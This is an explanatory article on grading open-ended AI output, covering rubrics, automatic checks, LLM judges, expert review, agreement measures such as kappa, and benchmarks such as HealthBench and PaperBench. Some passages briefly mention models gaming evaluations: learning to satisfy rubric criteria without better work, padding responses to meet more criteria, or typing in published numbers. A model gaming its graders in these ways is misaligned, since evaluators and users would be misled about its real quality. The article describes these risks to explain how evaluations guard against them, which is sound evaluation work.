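# Grading AI work that has no single correct answer: rubrics, automatic checks, and review by language models and experts

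## What it means to grade work that has no single correct answer

AI systems now produce work that people used to commission from professionals, such as legal memos, research proposals, and software patches. Someone has to grade that work to choose between systems, improve them, or decide whether a client can rely on the result. Grading is easy when a program can compare each output with an answer key, a stored list of correct answers. But much professional work consists of open-ended tasks, which can have many different good answers and have no answer key. The methods for grading these tasks come partly from education, where examiners have long marked essays, and partly from psychology and machine learning.

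A client who owns a chain of bakeries has lost a manager to a rival and wants a two-page memo on whether the non-compete clause in the manager's contract will hold up. One good memo concludes that a court would probably strike the clause down as too broad, and advises a settlement. Another good memo, on the same facts, concludes that a court would probably narrow the clause and enforce what remains, and advises going to court quickly. A bad memo makes the same prediction as the second, but it relies on a case about the sale of a business, where courts treat such clauses more leniently, and never mentions the difference.

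An answer key fails a good memo if it records "unenforceable" and passes the bad one if it records "enforceable in part." A longer key does not help much, because the quality lies in the argument and nobody can list every acceptable argument beforehand. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, defines an open-text answer as free prose for which no key can list every acceptable text. Thomson Reuters (2026), which sells AI tools to lawyers, names several failures that a predefined answer can miss. A memo can find the right doctrine and misapply it, reach a defensible conclusion while leaving out a material issue, or cite a real case that does not support the point.

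According to Nagl, grading outputs by their similarity to a model memo punishes defensible arguments that use other words and rewards copying. In German law exams, examiners may not legally mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues it consistently and with weighty reasons, but they may give it fewer points than a stronger one.

### Four ways to grade the memo

A rubric is a written list of criteria, with rules for turning judgments on them into a score. A grader marks each criterion as met or unmet, or rates it on a scale. For the bakery memo, one criterion might be "explains whether the court may narrow an overbroad clause", worth two points. According to LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026), a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey has more than 1,200 tasks and more than 75,000 expert-written criteria, or about 60 per task. The alternative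 to adding up criteria is a holistic score, which is a single grade for the whole memo.

A heuristic check is a fixed rule or formula that a program applies without judgment. It can test whether the memo fits on two pages, whether every case it cites exists in a database, or whether a software patch passes a unit test. Such checks cost almost nothing to run and give the same result every time. But a database lookup cannot establish that the case about the sale of a business is the wrong one to cite.

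An LLM judge is a language model instructed to grade another system's output. The instructions may contain a rubric, an exemplary memo, or just a request for a number from one to ten. A judge can grade thousands of memos overnight and give reasons for each grade. It can also have biases, such as self-preference, a tendency to favour output from itself or its own model family.

In expert review, people qualified in the field grade the work under a set procedure that fixes what they read, what they know about the author and how they settle disputes. An experienced employment lawyer can recognise a good argument that no rubric writer foresaw. The main obstacle is the time experts need. For *JudgmentBench*, a dataset of graded legal work described below, 51 lawyers spent about 242 hours on outputs for 30 tasks, and their time was valued at an estimated $48,500.

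A rubric is a standard that an expert, an LLM judge or, for the simplest criteria, a program has to apply, so these four methods are not direct alternatives. A comparison of "rubrics" with "LLM judges" means little unless the reader knows who or what applied the rubric and what instructions the judge had. The next section covers how points and weights combine into a score.

### Scoring one output or comparing two

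Any grader can either score one memo on its own, which yields a grade to compare with a pass mark, or judge which of two memos is better (a pairwise comparison). Many pairwise comparisons yield a ranking, usually through a statistical model that gives each memo a strength and predicts the winner of a pair from the difference in strengths.

Whether graders score outputs with a rubric or compare them in pairs can matter a good deal. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods with practising lawyers on the same 30 legal tasks. The researchers instructed a language model to write outputs at three quality levels. Each lawyer either scored a task's outputs with a rubric legal experts had written for it or compared the outputs in pairs. The researchers then pooled the judgments on each task and checked whether they recovered the intended order. On a scale where 1 is the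 same order and 0 is no relation, comparisons averaged 0.908 and rubric scores 0.150. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes each against 4.7 for a rubric score.

Those two correlations exaggerate how much comparisons and rubric scores differ on single judgments. With only three levels to rank, a small edge in each judgment can produce a perfect ranking once enough lawyers' judgments are combined. Individual comparisons favoured the better output 66.9% of the time, and rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time. The better outputs were also longer. Yang and colleagues reversed the lengths in a follow-up and estimate that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length, though they note that a thorough legal analysis may need more words.

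Even so, the result is a strong reason not to assume that an expert-written rubric will order work correctly. It does not make comparison the better method for every purpose. The better of two bad memos still wins, and a client with only one memo needs to know whether it is good enough to act on. Whoever wrote the losing memo also can't learn from a bare preference what was missing.

### Why graders disagree

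Suppose two lawyers read the bakery memo, and one passes it while the other fails it. There are three quite different explanations.

Two lawyers may grade the same memo differently because one of them made an error, such as not noticing that the cited case concerned the sale of a business. That lawyer would change the grade after seeing the passage. They may also disagree because the criterion is unclear. If it says "addresses enforceability", one lawyer may accept a single sentence on the point while the other expects an analysis, and clearer wording would resolve the disagreement. But even if both have read the memo carefully and understand the criterion in the same way, one may want a firm recommendation while the other wants the client to see how uncertain the law is. This is a difference of values or taste, which rereading the memo will not resolve.

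Grader error and unclear criteria are measurement faults that whoever runs the grading should try to eliminate. Legitimate differences in values are real differences among the people the work is for, and averaging them may produce a grade that matches nobody's view. Someone has to either decide whose preferences count or report the disagreement.

It can take some investigation to tell why graders disagree. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three annotators whether small edits made a scientific sentence claim more than its evidence allowed. On one batch of 46 edits, which mostly added a descriptive phrase to a name, one annotator saw a stronger claim in 32, while the other two almost never did. That annotator probably wasn't careless, having agreed well with the others on the main batch. The written instructions left open whether naming a thing more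 precisely changes what a sentence claims.

Nagl reviews a study of Thai bar-exam essays in which agreement among three examiners was 0.36 overall, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but 0.75 where the grading regulation was explicit. These figures are rough because the study covered only 15 answers. Where the regulation gave no guidance, 22 of 26 LLM judges gave scores that matched or came close to the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority reading, which was also defensible. Treating the majority grade as the truth would therefore count the dissenting examiner as mistaken and the judges as accurate.

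How much disagreement is a matter of taste? For everyday chatbot answers, probably most of it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people had judged the same pairs of answers. People disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers then read samples of these cases and labelled the causes, often more than one per case:

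| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The last row mixes kinds of disagreement, because some people miss an error and others see it but think it minor. The researchers also had to use judgment in assigning the labels, and they agreed only moderately with each other. These shares should not be carried over to legal work, because a legal memo with a fixed length and a professional format leaves less room for taste than a chatbot answer about which necklace to give as a present. They do show that not every disagreement is noise.

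The grading form can also cause disagreement. If it allows only one answer, a person who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable has to pick one, and two people with identical views may pick differently. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, propose letting people mark every answer they consider reasonable. They tested five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The judge that agreed most with a single "correct" label per comment, the usual check, performed 34% worse than the judge they selected when they allowed for several reasonable answers.

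### Consistent graders can be wrong

Reliability is how closely repeated or independent gradings of the same work agree. One can test it by giving the same memo to the same grader again or to another grader. LLM judges do not always repeat their own scores. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), twelve judge models rated the same responses ten times each, and at least one rating in five differed from the score the judge gave most often.

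Validity is how far a score measures the quality that graders want to measure. A program that gives a legal memo one point for each case it cites, up to ten, is perfectly reliable because it always gives the same memo the same score. But its validity is poor, because it gives full marks to a memo that cites ten irrelevant cases and one point to a memo that correctly rests its whole answer on the one governing decision. Chen and colleagues compare such a grader to a thermometer stuck on one reading.

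A language model can grade consistently and still be biased. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as judges of paired answers. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, was the most repeatable among those whose consistency was measured, scoring 0.992 out of 1. Each model judged every pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have chosen the answer in a given position half the time. Qwen 3 8B was off by 19 percentage points, and repeating this mistake raised its consistency score.

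A judge can also be stable because it misses changes that matter. Chen and colleagues made small edits to sentences and had people confirm what each edit did. Some edits changed only the surface, such as format or word order, while others made the claim stronger or broader, for example by removing a hedge. Averaged over seven judges, the verdict correctly stayed the same after 94.5% of the surface edits, but it changed after only 31.9% of the edits that altered the claim. In the bakery memo, the difference between "a court may narrow the clause" and "a court will narrow the clause" could decide whether the client sues.

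Adding more judges does not help if they are all asked the wrong question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study that was meant to count the falsehoods asserted by AI agents working in teams. The judge instead flagged any contradictory statement, including an agent's report of a teammate's mistake. Labels from three capable judges led to the same wrong result. Because such reports were more common under one of the conditions being compared, the error biased the comparison rather than just adding noise.

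Low reliability does limit validity, since grades that scatter at random cannot follow quality closely. Averaging helps with the scatter. In a 1968 study that Nagl cites, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, and the mean of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. That is just what the standard formula for averaging predicts. If one grader has reliability r, the mean of k graders has

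reliability of the mean = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

and with r = 0.58 and k = 17 the result is 0.96. Two professors would reach 0.73. The formula is no help with faults that the graders share. Nagl reports that law exam grades rise with length, legible handwriting and legal jargon, and a panel of 17 that all like jargon will produce a very reliable preference for jargon.

### Measuring agreement

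The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which two graders give the same grade:

agreement rate = cases with the same grade / all cases

Its weakness is that two graders can agree often by luck, particularly when both give nearly everyone the same grade. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

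kappa = (agreement rate − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is at chance level, and negative when it is below chance. For pass/fail grades, chance agreement is the share that grader A passes times the share that grader B passes, plus the share that A fails times the share that B fails.

Say two graders read 100 memos, each passes 90, and they agree on 84. Only one set of counts fits:

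| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| A fails | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The agreement rate is 0.84, but chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. As the bottom row and the right-hand column show, each grader failed ten memos, but they failed only two of the same ones, and we would expect one by chance. If each grader had passed 50 memos instead of 90, the same agreement rate would have given a kappa of 0.68.

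*Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compared the stages at which two companies' AI systems failed across 7,763 cases. The stages matched in 95.1% of cases, but they would have matched in 93.0% by chance because nearly all failures fell in one stage. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.29.

Researchers disagree about what to do in such cases. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rated the form of legal summaries. They gave the same score 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11 because nearly every score was a 4 or a 5. It would be odd to conclude that they disagreed about the summaries. For this reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa and reports the agreement rate with PABAK and Gwet's AC1, two substitutes that estimate chance agreement differently. For the 100 memos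 above, PABAK is 0.68 and AC1 is 0.80, while kappa is 0.11.

These figures measure different things, so the right one to use depends on the purpose of the grading. The two graders agree perfectly on the overall pass rate, which both put at 90%, but they are nearly useless for catching bad memos before they reach a client, as kappa shows. It is safest to publish the full table of counts, or at least to report several measures together, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does.

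Agreement figures are also comparable only if they cover the same cases. Norman and colleagues report that 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot answers with human preferences, corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48, and they attribute the gap to chance. But at the chance level they give, one third, 85% agreement would yield a kappa of about 0.78. Chance explains only part of the gap, because their agreement rate leaves out the cases that people called a tie and their kappa apparently includes them.

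Three other measures are common in this field. Researchers use Krippendorff's alpha when there are more than two graders, when some grades are missing, or when small disagreements should count less than large ones. They use the intraclass correlation for numerical scores, to estimate how much of the variation comes from the work and how much from the graders; the professors' 0.58 is an example. They use rank correlation when only the order of the outputs matters, as in the lawyers' comparisons above. A high correlation does not mean the grades are correct. Nagl points out that it can be perfect even when every grade is three points too high. Such an error does not affect a ranking, but it can change whether a piece of work passes.

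### What each type of study can answer

The evidence on grading comes from six types of study. Several test a grader against human labels, which are grades given by people, so any flaw in those labels carries over into the result.

| Type of study | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two methods on the same work | Do a cheap check and a careful review favour the same outputs? | Which method is right when they differ |
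| Agreement among experts | How much would the grade change with a different expert? | Whether the experts share a bias |
| Test of LLM judges against human labels | How often does a judge give the grade that people gave? | Whether the people's grades were sound |
| Controlled experiment | Does changing one thing, such as the rubric's wording or the order of the answers, change the score? | How often that situation arises in ordinary use |
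| Statistical theory | How far can one correct an average score for a grader's known errors? | Whether its assumptions hold for a given grader |
| Training against a rubric | Does the score still follow quality once a model has learned to raise it? | Whether another rubric or judge would hold up better |

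## How a rubric is written and turned into a score

To write a rubric, people usually first decide what the score is for, then collect good and bad outputs, write criteria, describe the points on any scale, set weights, have two graders try the rubric on the same work, and revise it.

A law firm writing a rubric for memos like the one on the bakery manager's non-compete clause needs different criteria depending on how it will use the score. If the firm is choosing between two AI systems, it needs criteria that separate them, so a criterion that every memo meets doesn't help. If a partner is deciding whether one memo can go to the client, the rubric should cover any defect that would make the memo unsafe to rely on, even a rare one. A developer who plans to train a model on the score also has to worry that the model may learn to satisfy the criteria without writing better memos.

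The firm then reads good and bad memos to find out what goes wrong in practice. It needs several good ones, since criteria drawn from a single memo tend to fit only that memo. The same problem can arise in *MedRealMM* (2026), a test based on Chinese online medical consultations, where a language model drafts each rubric from the doctor's original reply. Physicians then review the draft in rounds, adding missing criteria, correcting weights and removing criteria that fit only that reply.

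A good criterion measures one thing, describes something a grader can observe, and is relevant to the purpose of the score. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) takes these three properties from research on educational testing. A criterion such as "accurate and well written" measures two things, so a grader has no correct way to mark a memo that is accurate but clumsily written.

Exact wording helps too. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) advises rubric writers to use "correctly cites creatinine as 0.9 mg/dL" rather than "mentions the creatinine value", because an answer with the wrong value would also satisfy the second version. It also recommends checking the reasoning wherever the conclusion is debatable. This is essential for the bakery memo, since a criterion that required the memo to call the clause unenforceable would accept only one answer to a debatable question.

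### Making "well argued" checkable

The firm might replace "well argued" with five criteria that a grader can mark as met or unmet:

- States the legal test for non-compete clauses and cites an authority that supports it.
- Applies the test to this clause's duration, area and range of forbidden work.
- Explains whether the court may narrow an overbroad clause.
- Presents the strongest argument for the other side and answers it.
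- Gives a recommendation that follows from its prediction of what the court will do.

Lawyers are more likely to agree on these criteria, and whoever wrote a weak memo can see what is missing. But a memo can now meet all five criteria in separate paragraphs that don't add up to an argument. It also gets no credit for spending most of its two pages on the point that will decide the case. Nor does it get credit for arguing that the owner broke the contract first by withholding the manager's pay, which might release the manager from the clause, because nobody thought of a criterion for that. The firm can add a sixth criterion for the reasoning as a whole, though graders will agree on it less.

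Specific wording may also improve agreement less than one would expect. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed physicians' verdicts on 34 criteria from HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark. Physicians disagreed more over criteria with evaluative wording, but wording, criterion length and response length together explained only about 1% of the disagreement. Physicians had already agreed on these criteria as a group, so the study cannot show how much graders would disagree over a criterion as vague as "well argued".

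### Types of criteria

The five criteria above are yes/no. An ordinal criterion has ordered levels, and its author should describe what a grader would see at each. A memo could get 0 for ignoring the other side's argument, 0.5 for mentioning it without answering it, and 1 for answering it. With labels such as "fair" and "excellent", each grader would have to decide what the labels mean. A nominal criterion sorts outputs into unordered categories, such as "wrong law", "wrong facts" and "no error", and the author gives each category a value.

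Rao and Callison-Burch tested all three types of criterion on 100 chatbot conversations. A language model had written both the conversations and the reference labels. On the one yes/no criterion, factual accuracy, a Gemini judge matched the label 87% of the time. On the four ordinal criteria, it matched only 38% to 58% of the time, but was within one step 85% to 93% of the time. On the one nominal criterion, whether the response was too short, too long or about right, it matched 81% of the time but identified only 14% of the overlong responses. The test included too few criteria to show that one type is more reliable than another.

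Some criteria apply to every task, and others to only one. General criteria such as "cites only real cases" save work and allow comparisons across tasks. But a task-specific criterion is needed to catch a memo that relies on a real but inapplicable case, such as one about the sale of a business. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, uses both kinds, with a larger share of general criteria for simple cases and of task-specific ones for complex cases.

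### From points to a score

Weights express how much each criterion matters. ResearcherBench, a set of questions about AI research, gives 1 point for nice-to-have details, 2 for supporting points and 3 for core findings. Many rubrics also have negative criteria, which describe errors. On these, "met" is bad news, since it means that the output contains the error. The usual formula is

score = (positive points earned − penalty points) / maximum positive points

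with any result below 0 raised to 0. Suppose a grader marks the bakery memo as follows:

| Criterion | Points | Verdict | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains whether the court may narrow the clause | +10 | met | 10 |
| Gives a recommendation that follows from its prediction | +5 | unmet | 0 |
| Relies on a sale-of-business case without noting the difference | −8 | met | −8 |

The memo's total is 2 and the maximum is 15, so its score is 2/15, or about 0.13. The maximum does not include the 8 points deducted for the misused case, because avoiding an error earns no points. Without that error, the memo would have scored 10/15, or about 0.67. If it had misused the case and also missed the +10 criterion, its total would have been −8 and its score 0, the same as for a blank page.

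Two teams can report different average scores from identical verdicts, depending on whether they apply the limit at 0 before or after averaging. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) applies it to each response's score. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that evaluates medical AI, applies it only to the average. If two responses score 0.6 and −0.4, the first method gives an average of 0.3 and the second gives 0.1.

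A penalty may be too weak for an error that should fail the whole memo. On a rubric with 60 positive points, a memo that meets every positive criterion but cites an invented case, at −8, still scores 0.87. The firm can instead decide that any memo citing an invented case fails. PhysicianBench, one of the tests in *InclusionMed*, treats every requirement this way. Its 100 cases contain 670 checkpoints, and an AI agent working with electronic health records completes a case only if it passes every checkpoint in it. An agent that passed each checkpoint 90% of the time, independently of the others, would complete only about half the cases. This is a sensible way to test whether the agent can work unsupervised, but it gives the same result for an agent that nearly succeeds and one that does nothing.

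Weights can also decide which of two memos wins:

| | Memo A | Memo B | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains whether the court may narrow the clause | met | unmet | 5 | 8 |
| Recommends a next step | unmet | met | 3 | 3 |
| Summarises the clause accurately | unmet | met | 3 | 3 |
| Score of memo A | | | 5/11 = 0.45 | 8/14 = 0.57 |
| Score of memo B | | | 6/11 = 0.55 | 6/14 = 0.43 |

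Memo B wins under the first set of weights and memo A wins under the second, although the memos and the verdicts are the same. No choice of weights could reverse the order if one memo met all the positive criteria the other met, plus at least one more, and made no extra errors. In all other cases, it is worth computing the ranking under several plausible sets of weights and reporting whether the order changes.

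*GAPS* (2025), a competing medical benchmark, criticises HealthBench because people set its weights by hand without explaining why one point counts more than another. GAPS generates its criteria from clinical guidelines and the evidence behind them, which makes the criteria easier to trace. However, strong evidence for a recommendation does not show how much that recommendation matters to a particular patient.

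Weights can also be estimated from past grades. Rao and Callison-Burch had chemistry exam answers with a total score and a yes/no mark on each criterion, but no record of what each criterion was worth. They looked for the weights that best reproduced the totals. On three of the four questions the fit was nearly perfect, with most criteria worth close to 1 or 2 points. The fit was poor on the fourth, partly because the graders had given 13 answers full marks without ticking any criteria, apparently judging each answer as a whole rather than by the rubric.

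### Trying the rubric out

Before relying on the rubric, the firm should have two lawyers apply it separately to the same memos. They should compare verdicts on each criterion, because disagreements can cancel out in the total scores.

On the chemistry exam, for example, an LLM judge matched the human graders on 81% of decisions overall, but on only 5 of 32 for a criterion that gave credit to answers that "partially" explained how two kinds of energy are related. A separate criterion covered full explanations. The human graders apparently never gave credit for both, while the judge may have counted a full explanation as a partial one too. If so, adding a few words to the criterion would solve the problem.

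A pilot can also show whether the rubric is the right length. Physicians working on *ClinConsensus* found that short rubrics missed the core of a case and long ones spread the points over minor details. Most cases needed 28 to 32 criteria, so the physicians settled on 30.

A harder problem is that people change their minds about the criteria while they grade. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine people who had built products with language models. The participants set up automatic checks for a model that picked out well-known names from tweets and described each in a sentence. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria and wrote several candidate checks for each. The participants marked outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen then chose the checks that best matched their marks.

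The participants had to grade outputs to discover the criteria they needed for grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Participants added criteria when they saw new kinds of error, and they reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing the model's outputs, they wanted to require this of only most names. One of these two also marked some outputs as bad just to stay consistent with earlier marks.

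Some of this is learning, as when a teacher discovers a common misunderstanding halfway through a pile of exams. But changing "all" to "most" may also lower the standard to whatever the model produces, and the study can't distinguish the two. The study was also small, with one suggested task and at most 40 minutes per person. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because the criteria depended on the outputs, but they did not test this.

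Even so, it would be unwise to finalize a rubric without looking at any outputs. But if the firm keeps changing its criteria while it compares two AI systems, it can't compare memos graded before and after a change, and it may end up fitting the criteria to the system it saw first. A reasonable compromise is to revise freely during the pilot, freeze the rubric, and run the comparison on memos not used in the pilot. If a later system makes a new kind of error, the firm can issue a new version and regrade everything with it. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests summaries of medical evidence, takes a similar approach. Physicians are now reviewing its draft criteria. The plan is then to freeze them as version 1.0, rescore the results, and report how many criteria the physicians kept, edited and deleted.

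### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, consists of 5,000 realistic health conversations, each ending with a message that the tested model has to answer. TechRound reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries worked on it and that its rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. Doctors wrote the criteria and gave each between −10 and +10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) cites two of these criteria. A response earns 7 points if it states that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and it loses 8 if it recommends a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one.

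Ravichandran and colleagues show how a rubric scored a response to a message about a patient with haemophilia who keeps bleeding and losing blood pressure. The response earned 7 points for recommending fluids, but it never told the user to call for emergency help. It therefore missed 10 points for an early call for help and received a 10-point penalty for failing to direct the user to emergency care. It also missed 8 points for the exact dose of clotting factor. The total was −3 out of 25, so the score was 0. Without the penalty, the score would have been 7/25, or 0.28. Two criteria covered the missing call, so that one omission lowered the total by 20 points. The physicians may have wanted this in an emergency, but rubric writers should check for such pairs because they can double a weight by accident.

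Each criterion belongs to one of five categories: accuracy, completeness, communication quality, awareness of context, and following instructions. Scores can then be reported by category, which is more useful than a single number. When Agnoli and colleagues graded the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results in September 2026, the summaries earned 38.2% of the available points overall, with 54.2% for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness.

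A language model, GPT-4.1, decides whether a response meets each criterion. To test this grader, OpenAI collected 60,896 physician verdicts on 29,511 response-criterion pairs. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, 77% of the verdicts were "met", and physicians disagreed with each other on 22.5% of the pairs.

OpenAI measured the grader's agreement with physicians using macro-F1. For the verdict "met", F1 combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that matched the physicians' with the share of the physicians' "met" verdicts that the grader also gave. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "unmet". Like kappa, it is low for a grader that always chooses the more common verdict. Here, such a grader would match physicians 77% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44.

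GPT-4.1 reached 0.71, and the average physician reached 0.65 when compared with other physicians. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the test on 3,000 examples and found 0.707 for GPT-4.1 and 0.681 for physicians. The result depends on the model, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached only 0.62 in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026).

These figures do not show that GPT-4.1 is a better judge than a physician. A grader that stays close to the majority view will agree with a randomly chosen physician more often than two physicians with independent views agree with each other. The test also covered only 34 general criteria that appear in many conversations. Nearly all of the 48,562 criteria apply to a single conversation, and the test provides little evidence of how well GPT-4.1 grades those.

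HealthBench is now much less useful for comparing the best models. *InclusionMed* ran eight models on it in 2026 and dropped it because the models' scores were too close together. The paper kept a newer version, HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases based on clinicians' own questions. This version deducts about 1.5 points out of 100 for every 500 characters in a response beyond 2,000, so a model gains less by adding material to try to meet more criteria.

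In spring 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on HealthBench Professional, and a version set up for clinicians scored 59.0, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Physicians' answers scored 43.7. That gap is hard to interpret because a busy physician may leave out things that a rubric lists but a colleague would not need to hear. By November, *InclusionMed* had tested 22 newer and older models on an index that averages HealthBench Professional with four other medical tests. Gemini 4 Argon came first with 49.1 out of 100. On HealthBench Professional, the index's top ten models all did better at communicating with patients than at making clinical decisions.

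### PaperBench

OpenAI's other large rubric of 2025, for *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), covers work that takes an expert several days. The researchers gave AI agents 20 machine learning papers and asked them to reproduce the results. The agents had to write all the code from scratch and did not see the rubric. Afterwards the researchers ran each agent's code on a clean machine, so that an agent could not type in the published numbers.

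Each rubric is a tree. The top requirement is that the agent has reproduced the paper's main contributions. This splits into requirements for each contribution, which split into smaller ones until an expert who knows the paper could check each in under 15 minutes. Graders judge only these smallest requirements, called leaves, as met or unmet. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves, from 69 for the simplest paper to 1,963 for the most complex. Of these, 3,674 concern whether the agent wrote the right code, 4,076 whether the code ran, and 566 whether the results match the paper. The results matter most in the end, but a rubric that checked only results would give no credit to an agent that did most of the work without matching them.

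A requirement's score is the weighted average of the scores of the requirements directly below it, and this repeats up to the top of the rubric. If a requirement has only two leaves, with weights 1 and 3, the first makes up a quarter of that requirement's score. If the requirement makes up half of the rubric, that leaf is worth 1/4 × 1/2, or an eighth, of the final score. Unlike a flat list, this structure keeps a part of the paper from gaining importance merely because it has many leaves. In the largest rubric, 1,815 of the 1,963 leaves concern whether code ran. If every leaf counted equally, those 1,815 would make up 92% of the score.

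Two research engineers drafted each rubric and colleagues reviewed it. One of the paper's original authors then corrected it over several rounds, which took weeks per paper. The weights reflect how important each requirement is, regardless of its difficulty. Starace and colleagues concede that other rubrics for the same papers would have been equally valid.

This method works better for reproducing papers than for writing legal memos. A published paper has fixed results, and its author can say what counts as reproducing them, so meeting all the smaller requirements comes close to meeting the larger one. It is harder to divide "well argued" into smaller requirements, and no author can say what they should be for an argument that hasn't been written yet.

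An LLM judge grades each leaf separately. To test several models as judges, Starace and colleagues graded attempts at five papers by hand and compared the verdicts:

| Grader | F1 | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | none |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |
| Human expert | taken as the standard | about $1,200 |

They chose o3-mini, which they regard as a reasonable but less accurate substitute for an expert. It can give different verdicts on the same work. The test contained no attempts designed to fool the judge. They also treated the human grades as correct without reporting how much two experts would have agreed, and agreement between experts turned out to be the main limit for HealthBench.

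In April 2025 the best agent in the main test, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On a subset of three papers, people who had or were working towards a machine learning PhD scored 41.4% after 48 hours, taking the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. Much stronger models have since appeared, so these scores are of historical interest.

A cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, keeps only the leaves about writing code and does not run the code. Researchers have used it since its release, for example in *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025). But o1 scored 43.4% on it and 24.4% on the full rubric, and its scores on the two were only moderately correlated, at 0.48. Interpreting a "PaperBench score" therefore requires knowing which leaves it includes.

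### Autorubric

HealthBench and PaperBench each came with their own grading software. Autorubric, released in 2026, is a free, general-purpose tool for applying any rubric with an LLM judge. The user lists the criteria, which can be yes/no, ordinal or nominal, and gives each a positive or negative weight. The software asks the judge about each criterion in a separate request, so that a good impression on one does not influence the next. It shuffles the options of ordinal and nominal criteria, because some judges favour an option for its position in the list. The judge must give a short reason for each verdict.

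The default instructions address an easy mistake in grading negative criteria, which is to mark a criterion as met when the response mentions an error without committing it. For example, if a memo warns the client not to rely on the sale-of-business case, the judge should mark the criterion for relying on that case as unmet, and the memo should lose no points.

The judge can also answer that it cannot assess a criterion, for instance because an attachment is missing. The user decides how to count that criterion, and the choice can change the score a great deal. Suppose a memo meets a +10 criterion and the judge cannot assess a +5 one. By default, Autorubric leaves out the +5, and the score is 10/10, or 1. If the user counts it as zero, the score is 10/15, or 0.67, and with half credit it is 12.5/15, or 0.83. Readers cannot tell from the score alone which rule was used.

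On the chemistry exam, a Gemini model using Autorubric gave the same verdict as the human graders 78.0% of the time, and 80.7% after seeing five graded examples. An older and much smaller model trained on the human grades reached 86.8%. In another test, two judges graded reports from three AI research systems on 65 questions. The judges ranked the systems in the same order overall, but on individual questions they agreed on the full order only 15 times.

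Rao and Callison-Burch state that the software does not check whether a rubric is any good. It returns a score between 0 and 1 for a vague criterion such as "accurate and well written", just as it does for a careful one.

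## Automatic checks compared with human review of the same work

Careful rubrics take weeks to write, so developers often grade AI work with heuristic checks, which a program can run in seconds. A check can pass bad work (a false positive) or fail good work (a false negative). The best way to measure how often each happens is to have people review the same outputs.

### Word overlap

The oldest checks for free text count the words that an output shares with a reference, a text that a person wrote for the same task. IBM researchers introduced BLEU in 2002 to grade machine translations, and ROUGE followed in 2004 for summaries. Both count n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words. BLEU uses runs of up to four words to measure precision, the share of the output's n-grams that occur in the reference. ROUGE emphasises recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the output. A variant,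 ROUGE-L, is based on the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. *Advancements in Radiology Report Generation* lists ROUGE-L among the usual measures for medical reports.

Suppose the reference memo for the bakery case says "the court will probably narrow the clause". Here is how two other sentences score against it:

| Output | Precision, single words | Recall, single words | Recall, word pairs |
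|---|---|---|---|
| the court will probably not narrow the clause | 7/8 = 0.88 | 7/7 = 1.00 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| a judge is likely to cut back the restriction | 1/9 = 0.11 | 1/7 = 0.14 | 0/6 = 0.00 |

The first sentence contradicts the reference but gets nearly full marks. The second means the same as the reference but shares only the word "the" with it.

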